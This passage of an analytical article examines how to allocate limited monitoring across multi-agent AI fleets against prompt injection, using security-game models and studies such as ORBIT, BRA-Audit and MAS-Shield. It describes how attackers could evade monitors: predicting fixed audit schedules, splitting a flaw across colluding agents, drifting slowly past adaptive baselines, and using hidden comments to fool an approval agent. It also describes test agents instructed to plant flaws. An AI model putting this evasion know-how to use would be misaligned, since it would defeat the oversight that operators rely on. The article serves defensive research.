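Some designs preserve more of the uncertainty in what subagents report. Claude Code's built-in research workflow uses separate subagents to check claims, and its report lists a claim as unverified if they can't complete the check. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated checker also reviews a subagent's actions and final report before the main agent receives the report. In principle, this could catch a mismatch between the two, like the one in Snowflake. Anthropic describes this review for subagents that Claude starts itself, so it may not cover those started by a workflow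 script. Such checkers can also make mistakes. PromptArmor says it used a hidden comment to get the agent that approves actions in OpenAI's Codex to let malware through.

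## Do attackers move to the agents that are watched least?

The researchers who attacked Snowflake's, ServiceNow's and Google's products were looking for flaws. A criminal would weigh what each agent is worth against the chance of getting caught. If the office manager began checking everything the orchestrator did, a criminal who noticed would have a reason to try the web reader instead. Game theorists have a standard model of this choice, but it is much harder to find evidence that people who attack AI fleets behave as the model predicts.

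### Security games

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards to protect all of its targets. The defender moves first and commits to a level of coverage for each target. The schedule is usually random, so a patrol might visit one airport terminal on 60% of mornings and another on 20%, but nobody can predict which mornings. The attacker studies the pattern and then picks the target with the highest expected payoff. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond.

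Displacement follows from this setup, because an attacker who knows the coverage and wants the largest gain will switch whenever another target offers a larger one. The theory can therefore show how far a rational attacker would move, but it isn't evidence that real attackers do.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these games for AI oversight. They point to the games' record in physical security, where the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used them to plan patrols. They make three proposals:

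- **Training.** An auditor decides which pieces of human feedback to recheck, knowing that some of the people who supplied it may be trying to corrupt the model.
- **Evaluation.** An organisation divides its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. The opponent can be plain uncertainty about where a model will fail, or "an attacker exploiting lightly monitored areas".
- **Deployment.** A company decides which model, or team of models, gets which task, expecting attackers to go for the tasks it gives to weaker models.

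The deployment proposal comes closest to a fleet, since an orchestrator often hands work to cheaper models. But none of the three proposals divides monitoring between an orchestrator and its subagents, and the paper reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows the payoffs such a game would need, because each model's risks on each task are often unknown and can shift quickly.

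### A fleet with four targets

An invented example shows what the theory predicts. A fleet has an orchestrator and three subagents. Hijacking the orchestrator is worth 10 to an attacker, hijacking any one subagent is worth 4, and an attack that the monitor catches is worth 0. The monitor can inspect one agent per job, and it always catches an attack on the agent it inspects. The four agents' chances of being inspected add up to 1.

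The value of attacking an agent is then its worth multiplied by the chance that the monitor is not watching it. With coverage of 0.25, for example, the value of attacking the orchestrator is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5.

| How the defender divides the coverage | Attack on the orchestrator | Attack on a subagent | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 4 | Orchestrator, for 10 |
| All on the orchestrator | 0 | 4 | A subagent, for 4 |
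| 0.25 on each agent | 7.5 | 3 | Orchestrator, for 7.5 |
| About 0.65 on the orchestrator, 0.12 on each subagent | 3.5 | 3.5 | Any of them, for 3.5 |

Putting all the coverage on the orchestrator displaces the attacker to a subagent, but it still cuts the attacker's gain from 10 to 4. Sharing the coverage equally keeps the attacker at the orchestrator, with a gain larger than 4.

The best split of coverage makes all four agents equally attractive to the attacker. If each subagent gets coverage *y*, the orchestrator gets 1 − 3*y*, so the split must satisfy 10 × 3*y* = 4 × (1 − *y*). That gives *y* = 4/34, or about 0.12, for each subagent and about 0.65 for the orchestrator. The attacker's expected gain is then about 3.5. Any other split would make the agent that lost coverage a better target.

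Ignoring the subagents therefore raises this defender's expected loss by about half a point, from 3.5 to 4. If each subagent is worth only 2, ignoring them adds about 0.1. The attacker can expect 2 when the defender watches only the orchestrator, and about 1.9 under the best split, which is about 0.81 on the orchestrator and 0.06 on each subagent. The danger of an unwatched subagent depends on what an attacker can get from it, and a subagent that only reads restaurant menus may be worth very little.

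The orchestrator also remains the attacker's better target until its monitoring coverage passes a threshold, which is 60% when subagents are worth 4 and 80% when they are worth 2.

Those thresholds assume a monitor that catches every attack, but real monitors miss some. Suppose a reviewer watched every step the orchestrator took but caught only 13.6% of attacks, the human testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment with swapped permission prompts. Attacking the orchestrator would still be worth about 8.6, and the attacker would keep targeting it. If Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89%, replaced the reviewer, the value would fall to 1.1, and the attacker would turn to a subagent. Anthropic measured those rates on single commands in coding sessions, so they are only illustrative here. Still, a fleet whose main safeguard is a tired human watching the orchestrator probably gives attackers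 little reason to target subagents instead. In this model, attackers become more likely to move to subagents as oversight of the orchestrator improves.

### What the example assumes

The attacker in the example sees the coverage. Kim and colleagues call full knowledge of the coverage unrealistic, though they think attackers can often learn part of the pattern. They defend the assumption as cautious, because a plan that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against a less informed one. That is a good reason to design defences for a fully informed attacker, but it doesn't show that real attackers will be fully informed. An attacker who knew nothing about the monitoring and guessed that it was equal everywhere would attack the orchestrator, so a defender who watched only the orchestrator would catch every attempt.

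Attackers seem to scout their targets. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, the most common goal in the attacks it reviewed from late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, the instructions that set out an agent's role, tools and limits. These instructions would help an attacker judge how valuable a target an agent is, but would seldom reveal whether anyone is watching it. An attacker would more likely have to learn that by seeing which attempts get blocked.

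The example also assumes that the attacker can reach every agent, but someone who hides text on a restaurant's website can directly reach only the agents that load the page, wherever the monitor is placed. Unlike the attacker in a security game, this attacker doesn't have to choose a single target. Leaving the text in place takes almost no effort and exposes every fleet that opens the page to the attack.

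In the example, the attacker and defender put the same value on each target, so a gain of 10 for one is a loss of 10 for the other. Their values could easily differ. A restaurant owner who wants AI assistants to recommend the restaurant would gain more from attacking the web reader, which writes the summary, than from attacking an email sender with a full address book. The office manager would lose more from an attack on the email sender.

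Finally, the example treats the four agents as separate targets, a common simplification in security games. But in OMNI-LEAK, text that misled the database agent also led the orchestrator and the notification agent to act. If every subagent gave an attacker access to the whole fleet, each would also be worth 10, and the attacker could still gain the full 10 when only the orchestrator was watched. That overstates the attacker's gain if the monitor can spot the attack when the subagent's report reaches the orchestrator. It is unclear how to represent tasks that depend on one another as targets in a game, and Kim and colleagues list this among the open problems.

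### Text planted on the web

The largest counts of real attacks cover hostile text on public websites. In April 2026, Google published a survey based on Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge whether each one fitted naturally into its page, and had people check the results. Most early matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote such phrases.

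Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had played pranks, such as changing the tone of any AI that read the page. Others wanted AI to add context to its summaries, favour their business, or leave their content alone. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files, but judged most of these to be experiments or pranks that were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives the rise only as a percentage, and the archive it used doesn't cover most social media.

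For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleague Giancarlo Pellegrino searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, largely by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in every 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. Check Point Research attributes all 15,387 to the 1.2 billion addresses, which overstates the number of injections found there by about a quarter.

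Most of this text seems to come from website operators. In the Common Crawl sample, operators put 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job postings, and only 1.8% came from users leaving comments. In the dinner example, the restaurant would be a more likely source than a hostile reviewer.

Their aims also differ from those of the attacker in a security game. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 4,000 of the injections as attempts to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 as attempts to detect AI visitors, and about 1,500 as attempts to improve or damage somebody's reputation. A publisher who wants to keep all AI systems away has no reason to single out the least watched one. Few people seem to be tailoring their attacks to a particular fleet, since 54 templates account for 95% of cases.

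Few of these attempts would work. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a page containing an injection. Models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and the smaller models complied most often. When the page kept its structure, such as headings and markup, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Both surveys searched for known phrases, so they probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. A phrase search could miss forgeries like those in Wang and Mannby's experiment, which looked like ordinary records. An attacker careful enough to study a fleet's monitoring would probably also avoid the stock phrases.

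The larger difficulty in studying displacement is that the surveys count injected text, not the agents it affected. Khodayari and colleagues identify the kinds of system that some of the text targets, including search tools, customer-support agents and hiring software. But neither survey records which agents read the text, whether they were orchestrators or subagents, or whether anyone was monitoring them. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* likewise reports injections observed on the web.

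### Alarms and incident records

Check Point Research, part of a security company that sells AI protection, has data that comes closer to counting attacks on working systems. It measured how often its tools flagged prompts as malicious in the first five months of 2026. The rate for short prompts stayed roughly level, but detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, when they approached 1% of everything the company observed.

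The company reads this as a sign that indirect prompt injection has become an operational threat, because long prompts often contain web pages, documents or the output of other tools. But part of the rise may simply reflect longer prompts, which Check Point Research says have become more common as agents take in more outside content. If the 1% is a share of all prompts, as the wording suggests, an increase in long prompts would raise it even if attackers did nothing new. False alarms could also explain some of the rise. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged harmless content at more than twice the rate that Check Point Research reports. The company's own tools may be much more accurate, but at such low rates a small change in false alarms could look like a surge in attacks.

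Even if every alarm was genuine, we can't tell from a prompt's length which agent received it. An orchestrator that reads a long report from a subagent has a long prompt too. The figures also come only from systems that Check Point's tools were inspecting, so they exclude any attacks on uninspected agents.

The security non-profit OWASP has gathered incident records on a larger scale. For the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. Prompt injection kept first place, though recorded cases don't fully explain the ranking, as shown by the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk,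 Despite Limited Incidents*.

Many of these records are incidents only in a loose sense, because a vulnerability database lists flaws that somebody found, and often nobody has exploited them. The same problem affects OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a separate review of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the review tracked 53 agent projects, including 28 coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. An advisory announces a flaw, and popular products attract more people looking for flaws. Claude Code's 22 advisories are therefore not a count of attacks on it, or evidence that it is more dangerous than a product with two.

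OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups. The one for July to September 2026 covers "selected major" incidents and disclosures, so the number of cases in it reflects the editors' choices.

A separate public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, holds more than 7,000 entries. Its table lists each entry's date, title, severity, risk categories and any CVE number, and its charts show the main attack methods and the products most often affected. Researchers could use it to compare vendors or years, but to compare orchestrators with subagents, or watched agents with unwatched ones, they would have to check the original reports, which may not include those details.

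The table shows how close each record comes to describing the agent that was attacked.

| Record | What it counts | Closest it comes to describing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hostile or unwanted text on web pages | The text's apparent purpose |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Confirmed injections on web pages and servers | The kind of system the text addresses |
| Check Point Research | Prompts its tools flagged | The prompt's length |
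| OWASP's records for the 2026 list | Vulnerability and harm reports | The category of risk |
| The public index | Disclosed incidents and flaws | The product |

None of them records the agent's place in a fleet or how closely anybody was watching it.

### Coding agents that strangers can start

One confirmed attack comes closer to the case of an agent that nobody is watching. Some software projects use a coding agent that starts automatically, without needing anyone at the keyboard, when, for example, a user reports a bug. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes flaws in Anthropic's version, since fixed, that could have let an outsider take over a project. RyotaK, who works for the security firm GMO Flatt Security, writes that attackers had already exploited variants of the configuration mistakes elsewhere. His timeline lists one case, an attack on 17 February 2026 on the automated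 workflow of Cline, another coding agent.

The configuration mistake that RyotaK describes in Cline let strangers give work to an agent that held valuable credentials. An attacker would want to exploit that whether or not anybody was reading the logs, so the case isn't good evidence that attackers choose agents because they are lightly supervised. RyotaK also doesn't report how closely Cline's developers monitored the workflow, and he describes no orchestrator that the attacker could have chosen instead.

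Help Net Security describes a broader campaign from the same period, carried out by an AI agent called hackerbot-claw. In February, the agent exploited badly configured automation in open-source projects. In March, according to Help Net Security, it obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, and released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. A backdoor in a shared package affects both orchestrators and subagents, so this attack did not target one over the other.

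Attackers look for weak defences. Check Point Research cites a count by the security firm GreyNoise of around 91,000 attack sessions probing language-model systems in a single quarter. But those sessions targeted servers left open to the internet, and an open server can be closely monitored. Bots that try every system they can reach will find the open ones without selecting for weak monitoring.

This could change as attacks become more deliberate. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. Cheaper attacks may not be more carefully targeted, though, since they could also make it easier to attack every agent at once without scouting first.

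### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied which agents in a fleet are monitored and then let an attacker choose a target. The closest study, *Is Monitoring Enough?* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), found that an attacker who selects agents strategically can still succeed when detectors monitor every message in a group discussion. It tested whether attacks can get past monitoring, not whether attackers leave a monitored agent for an unmonitored one.

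*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, warns that an attacker could evade observation by choosing a less monitored part of a system's storage, and that averaging alarms across a team of agents can hide one agent's odd behaviour. These are plausible risks that defenders should consider, but the catalogue doesn't report anyone exploiting them.

Without such an experiment, a high share of attacks on subagents is weak evidence that attackers seek out lightly watched agents, because they have other reasons to prefer subagents. Paul and Nandy's attacks succeeded about 19% of the time through user input to the orchestrator and 43% through tool outputs to subagents. If those rates applied to the invented fleet and no agent were monitored, attacking the orchestrator would have an expected value of 10 × 0.19 = 1.9, and attacking a subagent 4 × 0.43 = 1.7.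 If compromising a subagent were worth 5 instead of 4, the expected value of attacking it would rise to about 2.2, and the attacker would choose it even though neither agent was monitored.

Commercial data also support this. Lakera, a security firm now part of Check Point, studied 30 days of attacks on its customers in late 2025. In *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*, its head of research told eSecurity Planet that indirect attacks succeeded with fewer attempts than direct ones. Lakera sells protection against both, so it has more reason to stress the overall danger than to favour one kind over the other. If the finding holds, attackers may be turning to agents that read outside content simply because the attacks work there.

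A change in the monitoring would give better evidence than a single count. Suppose that 100 attacks reach a fleet in three months, 20 aimed at the orchestrator and 80 at the web reader. The owner then puts a strong monitor on the orchestrator. The next three months could turn out in several ways:

| Attacks on the orchestrator | Attacks on the web reader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Attackers did not react |
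| 5 | 80 | Some attackers gave up |
| 5 | 95 | Attackers moved to the web reader |

At least 80% of the attacks hit the subagent in all three outcomes, but only the last outcome fits displacement, in which attackers change targets. Even that outcome needs to be compared with similar fleets whose monitoring stayed the same, because attacks on the subagent can rise without anyone changing targets. Google's malicious category grew by 32% in three months, and growth at that rate would take attacks on the web reader from 80 to about 106.

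Researchers also can't rely on the monitor's own alarms to count attacks. A new monitor on the orchestrator will detect attacks there that previously went unseen, so recorded attacks on the orchestrator could rise while actual attacks fall. Attacks that moved to the web reader would trigger no alarms. Attackers would then appear to be moving towards the monitor. To avoid this, researchers would have to save everything that each agent reads and search all of it for attacks in the same way, whether or not the agent had a monitor at the time.

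## Where should a limited monitoring budget go?

A defender who decides to watch the web reader as well as the orchestrator still has to choose whether to check only the final result, every message, or selected points along the way.

Checking the final result takes one check per job, however many agents took part. But the checker has to make sense of the whole record, and in the dinner fleet the email may already have gone out by then. Checking every message finds problems sooner, but it takes more checks and raises more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one message in 100 would interrupt about 40% of honest 50-message jobs. Checking only selected points is a compromise, and its value depends on how well the defender chooses them.

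### What checking everything achieves

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that read every message and tool call. In their main coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed separate bugs in one shared project. The researchers told one agent to slip a security flaw into the code while doing its own job properly. A much smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, gave each message and action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more. It judged each item without seeing what came before.

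They also tried a harder case in which two agents colluded. Each made a change that looked harmless, and the flaw existed only when both changes were in place. For instance, one agent's code relied on the calling program to do a safety check, and the other agent's code called it without doing the check.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, with 50 tasks behind each figure.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
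|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that sees one item at a time | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor that also sees the agent's history | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% |

Each monitor cut a lone attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points. Neither measurably reduced collusion, although with so few tasks the first monitor's true effect could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The second monitor kept a separate history for each agent and never compared one agent's work with another's, which may be why the history didn't help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, warns more generally that filtering one message is not enough if an attacker can get the same effect another way.

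The first monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 honest jobs, but the agents tried another approach and completed about as much work as before. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false alarms from 27 to 3 but increased the lone attacker's success rate from 12% to 30%.

Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack instructions, which they say probably makes the defences look better than they are. The compromised agent had been told that a reviewer was watching, so it had some reason to be careful. But the same monitor covered every agent, so it could not move its attack to a less closely watched one. A language model decided which attacks had succeeded, and it agreed with a human in 91 of 100 sampled cases.

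### BRA-Audit: following unchecked work downstream

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of checks as an optimisation problem. It represents the fleet's work as a graph. Each point is an output, such as a message, an intermediate result, a piece of evidence or a tool's reply. An arrow runs from each output to every later output that directly depends on it.

The auditor is a language model. When it checks an output, it also reads the work that led to it, following each branch back until it reaches an output it is already auditing separately. If it finds nothing wrong, the fleet trusts the output for the rest of the round. If it finds a problem, the fleet blocks the affected work and redoes it.

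The budget is a fixed number of audits per round. BRA-Audit plans them before the round starts, using the graph built up so far:

1. It gives each output a weight, which is the number of rounds since the agent's last audit multiplied by one plus the number of downstream outputs.
2. For each output, it adds up the weights of that output and of every earlier output that can reach it without passing through an audit. This sum is the output's unchecked exposure.
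3. It adds together the exposure of all the outputs. An early output that nobody checks therefore counts again in everything that depends on it.
4. It picks the one audit that would reduce the total most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

The last step is a greedy method, which takes the best single choice each time because comparing all combinations would take too long in a large graph.

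This example uses four outputs from the dinner fleet, each depending on the one before, and leaves out the final report. Every agent was last audited one round ago, so the weights depend only on the number of downstream outputs. The budget allows one audit.

| Output | Weight | Exposure before any audit | Exposure an audit would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator's instruction to the web reader | 4 | 4 | 12 |
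| 2. Web reader's summary | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14 |
| 3. Orchestrator's instruction to the email sender | 2 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| 4. Email | 1 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 |

The total exposure is 30. Auditing the first output would take its weight of 4 out of the three later sums, removing 12. Auditing the second would take 4 + 3 = 7 out of the two later sums, removing 14. Auditing the third would take 9 out of the one later sum, removing 9, and auditing the fourth would remove nothing because no output follows it. BRA-Audit therefore checks the second output, the web reader's summary, because that removes the most exposure.

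The time since an agent's last audit can change which agent gets the next one. If the orchestrator had gone two rounds without an audit, its two outputs would have weights of 8 and 4. Auditing its first instruction would then remove 24, while auditing the web reader's summary would remove 22, so the orchestrator would get the audit.

With equal gaps and a budget of two, the method would audit the first two outputs and leave the last two unchecked. In the final round of a job, however, a separate rule makes BRA-Audit always audit the agent that produces the final result. This audit counts towards the budget, so if the budget is one, the final result gets the only audit, even though the formula assigns that audit no value.

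### How much the placement adds

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents solve coordination puzzles such as agreeing on a leader. They instructed 20% of the agents to spread wrong claims so that the task would fail. Tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost.

| Condition | Average score | Tokens |
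|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.82 | 26,700 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.44 | 39,500 |
| Attack, with TrinityGuard (monitors assigned in advance) | 0.76 | 55,000 |
| Attack, with BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54,500 |
| Attack, with PeerGuard (agents inspect one another every round) | 0.84 | 65,800 |
| Attack, with debate among the agents | 0.87 | 76,100 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to its normal level with 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, but it still used about twice as many tokens as an undefended fleet that wasn't under attack. PeerGuard and debate scored higher under attack than the undefended fleet did when it wasn't attacked, so some of their benefit probably came from correcting mistakes unrelated to the attack. The researchers argue that checking only at the end is a poor strategy, but none of the rival defences they list does this, so the results don't show how much worse it would be.

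They varied the budget on two other benchmarks, a set of 150 reasoning questions and an open-ended research task.

| Share of outputs audited | Reasoning score | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 40%, placed by BRA-Audit | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Raising the audit rate above 40% added little and increased false alarms. In runs without an attack, the auditor wrongly objected to 5% to 6% of jobs at the 40% rate and 12% to 16% when it checked everything. More frequent audits found problems earlier, which left less work to redo, but the extra audits used more resources than they saved.

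Placing audits at random delivered about 91% of BRA-Audit's improvement on the reasoning questions, a gap of six answers out of 150, and 85% on the research task. Random placement may have done this well partly because each audit also covers earlier work, so even a badly placed one can catch a mistake made several steps before. Keeping the compulsory audit of the final result would narrow the gap further, but it is unclear from the paper whether the random version did so.

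Another test also suggests that making sure no agent went unchecked for long mattered more than finding the most influential ones. When the researchers removed the time since the last audit from the weight, the AgentsNet score fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Removing the number of downstream outputs lowered it only to 0.79.

### MAS-Shield: watching the best-connected agents

An overlapping group had taken a simpler approach nine months earlier. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, rank agents by adding three measures of how central they are to the network:

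- **Degree** is the number of agents they exchange messages with directly.
- **Betweenness** is how often they lie on the shortest route between two other agents.
- **Closeness** reflects how few steps separate them from everyone else.

MAS-Shield audits the top 30%. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) uses the same three measures to place monitors outside AI.

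In MAS-Shield, three small models, drawn at random from a pool of auditors, check each selected agent's output. If all three approve, the work continues, and the system treats everything that led to the output as safe. If any objects, a panel of larger models votes. When the panel finds an error, the audit traces back through the agents that contributed to the output, as far as the previous audited agent or the start of the task.

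The main tests used six working agents, one of them malicious, in five network shapes. The attacks cut accuracy on question-answering tasks by an average of 21.4 percentage points, and MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points (92.5%). The researchers also compared it with random auditing and with auditing every agent. The table shows the percentage of commonsense questions answered correctly. In the star network, one central agent connects to all the others, much as an orchestrator connects to its subagents.

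| | Star network | Average of all five shapes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Attack, no defence | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Random agents audited | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Best-connected agents audited | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| All agents audited | 91.1 | 90.0 |

Here too, random checks recovered most of the lost accuracy. Checking the best-connected agents instead added 5 points in the star network, but almost nothing when all agents were equally well connected, as in a ring.

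The star result supports watching the orchestrator, because everything passes through it. That may be little help to a person who is already watching the orchestrator. In a fleet where subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, MAS-Shield would rank the orchestrator first and all the subagents tied for last. It would check a subagent's work mainly as the orchestrator passed it on, and Wang and Mannby's forged-record experiment showed how much evidence can be lost before then.

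When there was no attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for a majority-vote defence. On their own, the small models in its first stage wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of honest work, and the second-stage vote by larger models cut this to 2% to 3%.

MAS-Shield considers the possibility that an attacker controls some of the auditors. In one test, accuracy with a single compromised auditor fell to between 49% and 60%, lower than with no auditor, while MAS-Shield's accuracy stayed between 88% and 91%.

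This test is less severe than it appears, because MAS-Shield assumes that fewer than a third of the auditors are malicious. In a pool of six, that allows at most one, so every panel of three had at least two honest members. The reported MAS-Shield scores are also identical whether the attacker's auditor was placed deliberately or chosen at random, which suggests that the defence was not run separately for the two cases.

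### AgentSoV: finding where a failure began

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, choose observation points for a different purpose, to find where a failed job first went wrong. Their method comes from manufacturing, where an error at one station can show up as a bad fit several stations later.

They divide a fleet's run into stages and describe how the condition of the work changes:

xₖ = F·xₖ₋₁ + B·uₖ + H·zₖ + noise

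Here xₖ₋₁ is the condition inherited from the previous stage, uₖ is the information supplied to the current one, and zₖ is any fault that begins there. The matrices F, B and H describe how strongly each of these affects the resulting condition, xₖ. An observer sees only part of xₖ, through features of the stage's output. Once fitted to runs without faults, the model can predict what each stage should produce. A fault causes a pattern of departures from these predictions, both in the stage where it began and in later ones.

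A good observation point makes the patterns of different faults easy to tell apart. Suppose that the web reader may have been misled, or that the orchestrator may have chosen badly. These invented numbers show how strongly each fault would affect three outputs:

| Output | Fault in the web reader | Fault in the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader's summary | 1 | 0 |
| Orchestrator's choice | 0.9 | 1 |
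| Email | 0.8 | 0.9 |

AgentSoV scores a set of observations by the determinant of a matrix that measures the information in them. With two faults, two observations and equal noise, the score is essentially (ad − bc)², where a and b are the first observation's two numbers and c and d are the second's. The summary and the choice score 1, and the summary and the email score 0.81. The choice and the email score only 0.0001, because they respond to the two faults in almost the same proportions. An investigator who could keep only two outputs should keep the summary and the choice.

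On recordings of Magentic-One, AgentSoV located faults as accurately when it observed 10% of the stages as when it observed all of them. Even with every stage, however, it identified the exact faulty stage in only 39% of failures and the right agent in 62%. GPT-5.5 found the faulty stage 32% of the time when it read the whole record. On recordings of a single agent making a series of tool calls, AgentSoV needed to observe many more stages.

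Zhang and colleagues also hid one type of agent's output at a time. In Magentic-One, diagnostic accuracy fell most when they hid the web-browsing agent's output. This suggests that a fleet's web-browsing agent is worth recording even if nobody reads the record until something goes wrong. But in another set of runs, with five agents and deliberately inserted errors, hiding the output of either of two agents made the diagnosis more accurate.

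AgentSoV works on completed runs, so it can help an investigation but can't stop an email from being sent. Its analysis makes no calls to a language model and takes about 0.02 seconds per run on a laptop processor for the tool-call recordings.

### An attacker who knows the schedule

An attacker who learns where the checks fall might move elsewhere, as the security games predict. None of these studies tested that.

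| Method | How it chooses what to check | Attacker in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT's monitors | They check everything | Follows fixed instructions |
| BRA-Audit | Time since the last audit and number of downstream outputs | A fixed 20% of agents, which don't react to the audits |
| MAS-Shield | Connections | May work with a hostile auditor, but doesn't seek out unaudited workers |
| AgentSoV | Ability to tell faults apart | None |

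MAS-Shield looks the most exposed to such an attacker. It chooses its auditors at random but ranks the working agents by a fixed formula. As long as the network's layout doesn't change, the same agents stay in the top 30%, and an attacker who knows the layout can work out which ones they are.

BRA-Audit would be harder to evade for long, because an agent's weight grows with every round it goes unaudited. But the schedule has no random element, so an attacker with access to the graph and the audit records could calculate which agents will be checked next. An attacker who has hijacked only a web reader would probably not have that access.

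Random checks are harder to predict. In the tests with attackers who didn't react, random placement scored 0.04 to 0.08 lower than BRA-Audit and was about 2 percentage points less accurate than MAS-Shield. A defender might reasonably accept that loss to be less predictable. A defender could also place some audits by formula and the rest at random, so that every agent has some chance of being checked. This would be closer to the random patrols in security games, but nobody has tested whether it works better in an AI fleet.

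An attacker could also stay in a watched agent and adapt to the monitor. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied monitors that raise an alarm when a group of agents departs from its usual behaviour. A monitor with a fixed baseline flags agents that have legitimately learned something new, but one that updates its baseline can miss an attacker who changes slowly enough. They showed the second weakness in simulations and proved it mathematically for the kind of monitor they studied. They suspect, but have not proved, that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

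### Connections are a poor guide to damage

Neither BRA-Audit nor MAS-Shield accounts for what an agent can do. In the four-output example, the email has the lowest weight, even though it is the only output that can carry the address book to a stranger. The fleet also can't take back a sent email, whereas it can redo a faulty summary. Multiplying each weight by the possible damage would not solve the problem, because the formula credits an audit only for protecting later outputs. It would give no credit for checking the email, however dangerous the email was. BRA-Audit would be sure to check the email only if it counted as the fleet's final result.

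MAS-Shield's scores similarly leave out agents' privileges. If the web reader and the email sender each communicate only with the orchestrator, they get the same score, even though the email sender has the address book and the web reader has only a browser. AgentSoV also leaves out privileges, because it scores an output by how much it helps identify the source of a fault.

Two other methods use different rankings. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) describes M-Guard, a defence that ranks agents by the importance of their role as well as their position in the network. A supervising agent then checks the important ones more often. The importance of an agent's role is probably a better guide to its privileges than its number of connections, though an important role doesn't necessarily come with wide privileges. *MESA* (2026) ranks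 the channels between agents, using the shape of the network and trial runs on harmless tasks, and protects as many of the top-ranked channels as the budget allows.

A defender can also put the checks where agents use their privileges. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode by checking tool calls. Most calls pass a quick first check, and the rest go to a slower one that reasons about the action. Varying the depth of the checks saves money without leaving whole agents unwatched. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. A separate program screens the results for injected instructions.

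The same pipeline runs inside each subagent, with extra checks when the main agent hands over a task and when the subagent returns its report. The check at handover can refuse the task, but the check on the report can only add a warning. A misled web-reading subagent's summary could therefore still reach the main agent, with a warning attached if the check detected a problem.

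## What protects a subagent that nobody is watching?

A limited monitoring budget leaves some subagents unchecked. Designers can still reduce the harm by assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool one of these subagents and restricting what can happen next.

An attacker who hides a command on a restaurant's web page can steal the office manager's address book only if the web reader repeats the command in its summary, the orchestrator includes it in its instruction to the email sender, and the email sender acts on it. Blocking any one of these steps stops the theft, even if nobody ever checks what the web reader did.

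### Permissions that the model can't change

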